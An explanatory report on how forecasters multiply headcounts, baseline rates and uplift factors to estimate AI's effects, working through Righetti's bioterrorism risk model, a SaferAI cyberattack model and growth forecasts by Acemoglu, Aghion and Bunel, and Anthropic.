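# How trustworthy are multiplicative uplift estimates in forecasts of AI impact?

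## What is a multiplicative uplift estimate?

A multiplicative uplift estimate is a forecast of how much artificial intelligence (AI) will change the number of times something happens, whether that is a successful cyberattack or a finished piece of software. The forecaster multiplies three quantities:

outcomes with AI = headcount × baseline rate × uplift factor

The headcount is the number of people, firms or tasks the forecast covers. The baseline rate is how often the outcome happens per head, in a given period, without the AI in question. The uplift factor is the rate with the AI divided by the rate without it. A factor of 1 means the AI has no effect, and a factor below 1 means it lowers the rate.

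Take a firm with 30 programmers who each finish 2 features a month, and suppose that AI raises their output by half. The forecast is 30 × 2 × 1.5 = 90 features a month. The programmers would have finished 60 of these anyway, so AI accounts for only 30. The added effect uses the uplift factor minus 1:

added effect = headcount × baseline rate × (uplift factor − 1)

Crediting AI with all 90 features overstates its contribution by a factor of three. This error is largest when the uplift is small. The total is 11 times the added effect when the uplift factor is 1.1, but only 10% more than the added effect when the factor is 11.

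A mixed population needs a separate calculation for each group. Suppose that 15 of the programmers are seniors who finish 3 features a month and gain nothing from AI, while the other 15 are juniors who finish 1 feature a month and double their rate with AI. Total output rises from 60 features a month to 75. Multiplying 60 by the average of the two factors, which is still 1.5, would give 90. That is too high because the programmers who gain from AI are the ones who produced the least.

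Forecasters often include more factors, and AI may raise several of them. The models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They distinguish an "efficacy uplift" in the chance of success, a "volume uplift" in the number of attacks and a "target uplift" in the size of victim that attackers can reach. Uplifts to different factors also multiply together. If AI also let the firm run a team one-fifth larger, output would be 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 times as high, or 108 features.

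Analysts use this arithmetic in forecasts about attacks, economic growth and AI research. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) multiplies six factors to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics caused by lone attackers. Several growth forecasts use the economist Daron Acemoglu's formula, which multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average gain on those tasks. For AI research, analysts estimate how much AI speeds up the people who build it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, calls the effect of AI tools on software developers "an important input" to that acceleration.

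According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the word "uplift" presupposes an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and organisations use it differently: some mean any gain in human performance, others mean help to people who intend harm, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. In this report, an uplift factor can be above or below 1.

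### Where an uplift factor comes from

The most direct way to measure an uplift factor is a randomised trial, an experiment in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI and which form the control group. Without randomisation, a comparison of AI users with non-users would mix the effect of the tool with other differences between them, such as skill or enthusiasm. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomised tasks rather than people. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and for nearly all of these tasks a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

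Control groups usually have some access to AI. In safety trials they usually have ordinary internet access, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. If AI helps at all, this access pushes the measured uplift factor towards 1. A baseline rate taken from recent statistics may also include the work of people who use AI. Multiplying that rate by the full uplift factor would then count part of the effect twice.

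A trial can also measure either the effect of offering people AI, whether or not they use it, or the effect on those who use it. Each estimate should be applied only to the group it describes. If only 10 of the 30 programmers use the tool and their output rises by half, AI adds 10 features a month. Applying the users' factor of 1.5 to all 30 programmers would give 30 extra features instead of 10.

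Every measured factor comes with a range. Becker and colleagues put the true increase in task time between 2% and 39%. This kind of range is called a confidence interval, and it is usually given at the 95% level. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that over very many studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value if all the assumptions behind them held. The 95% is not the probability that one particular interval contains the true value. A credible interval does give that probability, but to compute one, the analyst must first state how likely different values seemed before the data came in.

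The ranges in forecasts are mostly credible intervals, commonly at 90%. Righetti estimates that about 20 million people worldwide have both a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and enough money to buy the equipment, with a 90% interval of 10 to 40 million. That range is based on a judgement about how well United States figures apply to the rest of the world. The interval from the software trial reflects how much the result might have varied by chance. It does not cover the risk that those 16 developers are unlike the people in a forecast, so a forecaster who uses a trial's interval unchanged for one factor in a product will usually have too narrow a range.

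### Converting between measures

Studies report their results in several units, but the formula requires a ratio of rates. The most common conversion is from time saved. If AI saves a share *s* of the time a task takes, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Anthropic had its model Claude estimate how long people would have needed without AI for tasks they had done with Claude's help, and compared this with the time the tasks took with AI. METR cites the resulting average saving of 80% and restates it as a speed-up of 5 times, since the tasks took a fifth of the time. This speed-up applies only to those tasks. The value uplift, which is how much more a worker's whole output is worth, is usually smaller.

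Speed-up rises more and more steeply with the share of time saved. Saving 50% of the time doubles the speed, saving 80% multiplies it by 5, 90% by 10 and 95% by 20. An error of ten percentage points in the saving barely changes the uplift factor near zero, but mistaking 80% for 90% doubles it.

If a task takes 19% longer with AI, it takes 1.19 times as long, so the uplift factor is 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84, not 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. Becker and colleagues measure the percentage change in time, and concede in a footnote that calling it "speedup" or "slowdown" is "a mild abuse of language", because those words refer to rates. METR's follow-up of February 2026 uses the same wording. It reports "a speedup of -18%" for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from −38% to +9%, where a minus sign means less time. As an uplift factor, the result is 1.22, with an interval from 0.92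 to 1.61. The interval includes 1, so AI may have made no difference.

Mixing the two units can change a forecast a great deal. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates growth using a factor called "labor cost savings (or productivity boost)", which it sets at 175.1%. A cost saving can't exceed 100%. If the number is a rise in output per hour, workers produce 2.75 times as much per hour, which corresponds to a cost saving of 64%. Using 175.1% in a formula that calls for the cost saving would then make the result 2.75 times as large.

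Uplift in success rates is ambiguous in a different way, because a percentage increase can mean percentage points or a relative change. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who could carry out a difficult laboratory procedure from about 1% to about 11%. This is a percentage-point uplift of 10 and an uplift factor of 11. Righetti's introduction also describes the result as "10% more" graduates, which a reader could take to mean a rise from 1% to 1.1%. In the same scenario, the share rises from 20% to 40% among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. That is twice the graduates' percentage-point uplift, but an uplift factor of only 2.

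The example also shows why forecasters cannot simply apply a factor measured in one group to another. Eleven times a baseline of 20% would be 220%, but a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Anyone who borrows a ratio from a trial therefore needs to know the trial's baseline. Medical statisticians ask for both the ratio and the baseline for a similar reason. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, point out that a fall in risk from 80% to 64% and one from 5% to 4% are both a relative reduction of 20%. Even their tutorial makes a mistake with percentages, calling a 5.3-fold risk "a 530% greater risk" as well as, correctly, a 430% increase.

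Some studies of yes-or-no outcomes report an odds ratio, which is different from a risk ratio. A risk is the chance that something happens, and the odds are that chance divided by the chance that it does not happen, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* works through an imaginary drug trial in which 85% of treated patients survive, against 70% of the others. The risk ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.2, but the odds ratio is 5.67 ÷ 2.33, or about 2.4. A forecaster who put 2.4 into the formula would predict that about 170% of treated patients survive. The two ratios are close only for rare outcomes, below roughly 10%, and the gap widens as the effect grows. For Righetti's graduates, the risk ratio is 11 and the odds ratio is above 12.

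| Reported result | Uplift factor |
|---|---|
| Task takes 80% less time | 5 |
| Task takes 18% less time | 1.22 |
| Task takes 19% more time | 0.84 |
| Success rate rises from 1% to 11% | 11 |
| Success rate rises from 20% to 40% | 2 |
| Survival of 85% against 70% (odds ratio 2.4) | 1.2 |

### Why forecasters multiply

Forecasters use multiplicative estimates mainly because they lack direct data. Nobody can count epidemics that lone attackers caused with the help of AI, or look up how much growth AI will bring over the next decade. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that little evidence links realised harm to AI systems, so it splits a risk into steps that experts can estimate one at a time. Each step can then draw on its own evidence, such as degree statistics for the headcount and a trial for the success rate.

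Splitting the forecast also shows where experts disagree. Two experts whose risk estimates differ tenfold may agree on everything except how many people would attempt the attack, and further research can start there. Righetti gives this as a reason for using numbers. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical prediction can be publicly shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in yearly damage and the damage statistics don't change, its makers know they have something to review. This check isn't possible when a forecast says only that risk will rise "significantly".

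Psychologists have tested whether multiplying makes forecasts more accurate. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people ten questions with known answers. Some guessed the answer directly, while others estimated components from which the researchers computed it. For the yearly number of car accidents in the United States, direct guesses were typically wrong by a factor of 93 and computed answers by a factor of 1.9. Computed answers were more accurate on five of the six questions whose answers had seven or more digits, but less accurate on three of the four with smaller answers. For yearly immigration from Argentina, the typical error was a factor of 5 for direct guesses and 47 for computed answers.

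MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting a question helps when the answer is extreme and very uncertain, when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and when the errors in the parts are not all too high or all too low. Their subjects had answered a newspaper advertisement and worked from memory, so the sizes of these errors are weak evidence about professional forecasters with data at hand. The conditions are still useful for judging whether to split a forecast. A forecast of rare attacks plausibly meets the first condition, since people have poor intuitions about chances of one in a million. Economic growth is a modest number with a long record, so multiplying is useful there more because it helps people trace the reasons for a forecast than because it has been proven to improve accuracy.

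### Two meanings of "trustworthy"

An estimate can be trustworthy because its central figure is about right or because its stated range reflects the real uncertainty, and it can have one of these qualities without the other. Suppose the firm forecasts 90 features a month and the programmers finish 75, so the central figure was a fifth too high. A range of 60 to 120 would still have been safe to plan around, but with a range of 85 to 95 the forecast would have failed in both ways. A single result can't show whether a forecaster's ranges are sound, since even a good 90% interval should miss one time in ten. That requires checking how often the ranges contain the truth over many forecasts. MacGregor and Armstrong's subjects did badly by a similar measure. Those who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but only 11% did. Those who estimated components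 expected 33% and achieved 9%, so splitting the question left most of the overconfidence in place.

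## How are AI-assisted attacks forecast by multiplication?

Righetti, who works at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, built his six-factor estimate only for epidemics that a "lone wolf" causes on purpose and that kill more than 10,000 people. He defines a lone wolf as one person or a group of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation.

### Six factors and three groups of people

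Righetti's formula is:

yearly deaths = actors × laboratory success × operational success × radicalisation × escalation × deaths per epidemic

The actors are people with a given level of education and enough money to make an attempt. Laboratory success is the share of them who could produce a known virus under good conditions. Operational success is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as the risk of being caught. Radicalisation is the chance that a person would seriously try in a given year, and escalation is the chance that a release would kill at least 10,000 people. Multiplying the first five factors gives the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts that probability into deaths.

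Skill varies widely, so Righetti makes separate estimates for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject ("science graduates" below), and everyone else. Each headcount is itself a product:

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per year group, United States | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Year groups counted | 16 | 25 | 40 |
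| Share with enough money | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| World total relative to United States | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million |
| Righetti's final figure | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |

The working-age population spans about 45 year groups. Righetti counts fewer than 45 for the first two groups because these degrees used to be less common and old skills go out of date. The United States has about one twenty-fifth of the world's people but a much larger share of its degrees and wealth, so he scales the US figures up by 3.5 or 4 rather than 25. He adjusts the final figures after comparing them with private sources.

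The other factors depend more on judgement. For laboratory success, 12 experts in an earlier assessment gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance and novices at most 5%. Righetti also drew on a survey he helped to run, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Their answers implied a success rate of about 11% for people with biology doctorates and 1% for science graduates, after allowing for those who would give up early. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%.

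He estimated the rate of radicalisation from comparable events. He judged that about two known plotters in thirty years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could, which he converted into 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. Attempts to assassinate US presidents are roughly ten times as frequent. He chose 0.03 per million for science graduates, 0.01 for others and 0.3 for people with biology doctorates, who are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed.

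The probability of escalation is the product of three judged probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%. They multiply to 16%, which Righetti rounds to about 20%. The last factor, 2.5 million deaths, comes from the history of natural epidemics.

### Reproducing the result

Righetti's main scenario supposes that a randomised trial finds AI raising the laboratory success of science graduates by 10 percentage points, and that AI also helps them to plan. It leaves out any safeguards that developers or governments might add in response. These are his central values, with an arrow where AI changes them:

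| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

For people with doctorates, the calculation without AI is 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0060 attacks a year. Adding the three groups gives 0.0087 attacks a year without AI and 0.0688 with it. One attack in five escalates into an epidemic, so the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.17% to 1.4%, an uplift factor of about 8.

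Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%, a sevenfold difference. His figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, and the middle result need not equal the product of the factors' middle values. The gap between multiplying by hand and the simulation is wider for deaths. Multiplying by hand gives about 4,300 deaths a year without AI and 34,000 with it, while Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000.

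Anyone repeating this calculation has to correct a label in Righetti's summary tables, where the row with 67%, 33% and 33% is headed as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". His working table lists nearly the same numbers, 65%, 26% and 26%, as success rates, and he explains that people with doctorates get the higher figure because they are better able to overcome the obstacles, so the label must be wrong. The result without AI is about 0.17% on either reading, but taking the label literally raises the result with AI to 2.4% and the uplift factor from 8 to more than 14.

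Righetti also gives three different values for this factor for the two larger groups: 33% in his opening summary, 26% in his detailed tables and 50% in a sentence of the main text. With 26%, the hand calculation gives 0.16% and 1.1%, close to his simulated results. With 50%, it gives 0.2% and 2.0%.

### What drives the rise

Changing the inputs one after another separates what a trial could measure from what Righetti assumes:

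| Change, each added to the ones above | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.17% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Doctorates' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.69% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.81% |
| Radicalisation doubles among science graduates and others | 1.38% |

The trial in the scenario would test only science graduates. When the changes are applied in this order, the graduates' higher success accounts for a third of the total rise in risk. That share depends on the order because a change adds more when the other factors are already high. The remaining two-thirds come from assumptions about the other groups and about motivation. Doubling radicalisation has the largest effect in the table, and without it the risk would reach only about 0.8%.

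Righetti explains the doubling in a footnote, saying that more people might be willing to try if they know that AI greatly improves their chances. This is plausible, since someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. But he offers no data to support a factor of two rather than 1.2 or 5. Three of his reviewers questioned increasing radicalisation at all, and one called it "too speculative".

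AI's help with planning, by contrast, does not increase the central result, because Righetti leaves the chance of operational success unchanged. The 1% of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory without AI are probably unusually able, so they would also do well at the practical tasks. The further 10% who succeed only with AI would be less able, and Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly makes up for this.

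AI also changes which group accounts for most of the risk, from people with biology doctorates, who make up 70% of it without AI despite their small number, to science graduates, who make up 63% with AI. The overall uplift factor of 8 is an average of 2 for people with doctorates, 22 for science graduates and 20 for others, so it depends on how likely each group is to attempt an attack. If people with doctorates were no more likely to try than science graduates, the risk would rise from 0.06% to 1.2%, an uplift factor of 18. Righetti's reviewers disagreed on this point, with four arguing that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise and two arguing the opposite.

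### Ranges and second opinions

Righetti rates the evidence high for the number of actors and for deaths per epidemic, medium for operational success, and low for laboratory success, radicalisation and escalation. The entire rise in the forecast with AI comes from laboratory success and radicalisation, two of the three factors with the weakest evidence.

His 90% intervals are correspondingly wide. The yearly risk lies between 0.02% and 1.4% without AI and between 0.15% and 12.75% with it. Annual deaths range from 146 to 35,000 without AI and from about 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Much of the uncertainty is common to both cases, so the overlap between the ranges does not mean that AI may have no effect. For example, if radicalisation were ten times lower in every group, both risks would fall tenfold and the uplift factor would stay the same.

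Righetti also asked six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting credentials) to estimate every factor and then the overall risk. Their overall estimates did not have to match the formula's result.

| Estimate | Without AI | With AI | Uplift factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, central values multiplied | 0.17% | 1.4% | 8 |
| Righetti, simulation | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
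| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| The six experts among them, median | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 |
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |

The reviewers' medians were close to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning, which probably influenced their answers. Individual reviewers differed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap. The experts among them also expected AI to have a smaller effect, with the number of capable people growing from 75,000 to 350,000, compared with 89,000 to 981,000 in Righetti's simulation.

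The survey by Williams and colleagues is a better check, because it asked for the overall risk directly and the participants had not seen Righetti's estimates. He says he did not know their answer of 0.3% when he made his own. But the two forecasts are not fully independent, because he used other answers from the same survey for several of his factors. They also cover different events. The survey asked about any epidemic of human origin with 100,000 deaths. Its higher death toll makes the event less likely than Righetti's, but including accidents and organised groups makes it more likely. The similar results suggest that the forecasters roughly agree on the scale of the risk, but they do not confirm either number.

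The survey's figure of 1.5% assumed several hypothetical AI capabilities, including matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent did not expect this until after 2030, but Williams and colleagues ran the comparison and found that AI models had already reached that level. Doing well on a test is a weaker condition than Righetti's, which requires people with AI to succeed in an actual laboratory. The experts also thought most of the added risk was avoidable. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if developers adopted safeguards and screening of orders for genetic material became mandatory.

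### A cyberattack model of the same form

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by researchers from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI and several other institutions, applies the same approach to computer crime. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack to get an expected yearly loss in dollars.

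The chance of success is again a product. The team divides each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumes that every step must work. Suppose an attack has six steps, each with an 80% chance of working if the previous step worked. The whole attack would succeed 26% of the time. If AI raised each chance to 90%, it would succeed 53% of the time, so a gain of one-eighth at every step roughly doubles the success rate.

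The SaferAI team starts from tests of AI systems on their own, rather than from a trial with people as Righetti does. They use two sets of 40 tasks: hacking-competition puzzles (Cybench) and real software flaws (BountyBench). Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI able to solve a task of a given difficulty. To do this, they must also judge how much an AI that can solve that task would help a criminal against a real company.

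The method takes a lot of expert time. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for one scenario, twice. The team approached 43 specialists, and the nine who took part covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. To cover all nine scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high. The human experts also disagreed most among themselves about quantities, perhaps because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One expert, who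 seems to have overlooked the baseline, gave a figure with AI that was only a third of the baseline without it.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The team had selected only scenarios in which they expected AI to matter, so this proportion cannot be generalized to all kinds of cyberattack. They also assumed that all attackers use AI and that no safeguards hold them back. They describe the results as illustrative, not as a forecast, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

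### The dispute over quantifying terrorism

Cyberattacks are common enough for the SaferAI team to draw many of its baseline figures from statistics and past cases. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, and specialists in terrorism risk disagreed about multiplying probabilities for such events long before AI became a concern.

One objection to multiplying is that attackers adapt, as Brown and Cox argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2011). Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for machines, which don't change their behaviour in response to inspections, but a terrorist may choose a target or a weapon based on where defenders are looking. Suppose ten attackers each have a 10% chance of success, so one is expected to succeed. If a new defence halves that chance, simple multiplication predicts 0.5 successes. But if four of the ten switch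 to another method that still works 10% of the time, the expected number is 0.7. Forecasters therefore can't estimate the factors for success and choice of method separately and then multiply them as if they were independent.

The other objection is that very rare events have no stable rate to estimate. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the United States government, raised it in a 2009 report on rare events. Righetti cites the group's point that comparing such forecasts with the past is a poor test of their accuracy. In his own results, a yearly risk of 0.15% gives a 98.5% chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind, and a risk of 1.05% still gives a 90% chance, so ten years without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates.

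Motivation also changes over time. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. Public records miss many cases. They show about 0.3 incidents a year involving the poison ricin in the United States, while some experts told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. He also acknowledges that specialists using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

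Righetti replies that decision-makers have to act under this uncertainty anyway, and that a simple model at least makes their assumptions visible. Following earlier writers on terrorism risk, he sets out the arguments for and against each value and seeks out experts who disagree. The top of his range for radicalisation is 100 times the bottom, both for people with doctorates and for science graduates. His doubling of radicalisation is a rough way to let attackers respond to AI, and he suggests that future models formally link radicalisation to laboratory success.

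This defence works better for the uplift factor than for the absolute risk. The uplift factor is the risk with AI divided by the risk without it, so an error in estimating radicalisation cancels out if it affects all groups equally. An error about how attackers respond to AI remains, since that response is part of the uplift.

Righetti nevertheless relies on the absolute numbers when he discusses policy. He values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". Without the doubling of radicalisation, there would be roughly 6,000 additional deaths a year, valued at about $55 billion. The scenario would then fall short of $100 billion but still meet OpenAI's definition, which also covers harm to thousands of people.

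## How is economic growth from AI forecast by multiplication?

Growth forecasts multiply a gain by a share of the economy in place of the headcount. They need no separate baseline rate because the result is a percentage of what the economy would have produced anyway. Most are about total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

### Hulten's theorem

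The multiplication rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving there

Suppose AI makes tasks that account for 5% of GDP 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, and if it uses those resources elsewhere, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.5%.

The theorem is a good approximation for small changes in an economy with competitive, undistorted markets. The market condition matters because the formula uses spending to measure a task's value, and spending measures value poorly when a monopoly or a tax makes prices differ from costs.

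The changes have to be small because people spend differently on a task once it gets much cheaper. For large changes, economists often replace the cost saving with the natural logarithm of the speed-up. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that this version assumes people do 1% more of a task when its cost falls by 1%, so their total spending on it stays the same. The choice hardly matters for modest savings, since a 27% saving counts as 0.27 in the simple version and 0.31 in the logarithmic one. But an 80% saving counts as 0.80 or 1.61, so the choice alone can double a forecast.

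### Acemoglu's ceiling

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, splits both halves of the formula in two. The share of the economy affected is the share of tasks exposed to AI times the share of those that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years. The cost saving is the saving in labour times labour's share of the cost. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, list the values he used:

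- Tasks exposed to AI, meaning that AI could significantly shorten them, make up 19.9% of GDP.
- AI would be profitable for 23% of these.
- It would save 27% of the labour, the average result of one experiment with writers and one with customer-service staff.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost.

The product is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, or 0.70% over ten years. The April 2024 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives a similar ceiling of 0.71%. The published version gives 0.66%, and a slightly lower labour share would explain the difference. Acemoglu then lowers the figure to 0.53%, arguing that the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, while some of AI's future effects will have to come from harder tasks.

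The first two factors reduce the result the most. Together they limit AI to tasks that make up 4.6% of the economy. Even if AI cut the labour cost of those tasks to zero, the formula would give a gain of only 2.6% over ten years.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel kept the formula and reconsidered the inputs:

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
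| Share of tasks exposed | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those profitable | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Labour saving | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.70% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Their result is 0.68 percentage points of extra growth a year, against 0.07 for Acemoglu. No single input looks extreme, but three are moderately higher than Acemoglu's, and together they raise the result almost tenfold. On a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of the factors add up, the share of tasks exposed accounts for about half of the gap, the share of profitable tasks for a third, and the labour saving for the rest.

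The evidence for the higher exposure figure is weak. It comes from a study that rated occupations by the abilities they require rather than by their tasks. It also isn't a share of GDP, though Aghion and Bunel assume that the GDP share would be similar. But the lower figure also depends on how exposure is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a task classification by the same research group that supplied Acemoglu's 19.9%, but finds that 42% of jobs are exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half of their activities. With 42% in place of 19.9%, Acemoglu's formula would give 1.5% over ten years.

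Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case against the 23%. It comes from a study that estimated the share of visual tasks American firms could profitably automate at the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will get no cheaper. The same study projected that the share would rise to about 50% in ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and to about 80% if they halved every year. We can't infer much about language models from either projection, because their share of profitable uses may be quite different.

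Aghion and Bunel's estimate of the labour saving adds an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu left out because its task was too narrow. They also treat a rise in output per hour as an equal percentage fall in cost, which slightly overstates the saving.

Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by setting every input to the lowest value they consider plausible and then to the highest. Acemoglu's estimate is at the very bottom of this range. Aghion and Bunel also looked at earlier technologies and found that productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year when Europe electrified in the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the American digital boom around 2000. These figures don't depend on any of the four inputs, but they are only relevant if AI resembles electricity or computers.

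### From conversations with Claude to growth

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, uses records of actual use instead of experiments. It is the source of the 80% time saving that METR cites, and it relies on Claude's own time estimates for 100,000 conversations. The study matched the conversations to O*NET, a database of the tasks in each US occupation. It weighted each task by the time workers spend on it, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all wages. It counted tasks that did not appear in the conversations as having no gain.

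In METR's summary of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of wages, and Claude makes these tasks 5 times as fast. The logarithmic version of Hulten's theorem then gives 0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177, which METR reports as a gain of roughly 17%. Spread over ten years, this adds 1.8% a year to labour productivity (output per worker or per hour). Multiplying by a labour share of 0.6 gives about 1.1% a year in total factor productivity (TFP).

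Much of this gain comes from the assumption behind the logarithm. If people kept doing the same mix of work, an 80% saving on 11% of their time would free 8.8% of their total time, and output would rise by 9.6%. The higher figure requires them to do five times as much of the work that AI has made faster, and the extra work has to be worth doing.

The Anthropic study's TFP estimate is about 15 times Acemoglu's. The gain per task accounts for a factor of 6 (1.61 against 0.27) and the share of the economy affected for a factor of 2.4 (11% against 4.6%). In *The AI Productivity Gap*, Adhikari (2026) puts the gap at about 16 times and attributes almost all of it to the speed-up per task, reasoning that both studies cover 18–20% of wages. That comparison leaves out Acemoglu's 23%, which has no counterpart in the Anthropic study. It also doesn't fit the Anthropic study's result, since 18% of wages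 and a speed-up of 5 would give 2.9% a year instead of 1.8%.

To test how well Claude estimates task times, Tamkin and McCrory gave it descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual hours. Its estimates ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers' own forecasts did, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50, where 1 would be perfect. But this correlation would be the same if every estimate were doubled, and Claude did tend to overestimate. If its estimates of the time without AI were double the true time, correcting them would give a speed-up of 2.5 times and a forecast of about 1.0% a year. The speed-up also depends on how long people take when they use Claude, which the test didn't cover. That time may include checking and correcting the result after the conversation ends.

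Tamkin and McCrory describe the result as an exercise rather than a prediction. They assume that everyone will use AI for these tasks within ten years, which could make the figure too high, and that AI will not improve in the meantime, which could make it much too low.

### Failed tasks, bottlenecks and rare tasks

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, repeated the calculation with a million conversations and a million requests that came through Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. They then made two corrections. They multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate, and they allowed for bottlenecks, as when a teacher prepares lessons faster but still spends the same hours in class. For the second correction they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a number for how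 easily one replaces another, at 0.5. These are the results in percentage points of labour productivity growth a year:

| Calculation | Conversations | Business requests |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both corrections are uncertain. The elasticity of 0.5 is an illustration. If it were 1.5, meaning that workers can easily shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up, the uncorrected 1.8 would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6. The success rates are again Claude's own judgements.

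The correction for failures may also be too small, because it counts a failed attempt as saving no time when it could lose time. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI and 12 minutes with it, and Claude succeeds two times out of three. Someone who has to start again without AI after each failure needs 32 minutes on average, a speed-up of 1.9. Applying this speed-up to 11% of wages gives 0.7 points a year, against 1.2 with the method of Appel and colleagues. Their method is reasonable if people can tell in advance which parts of a task Claude will get right and use it only for those.

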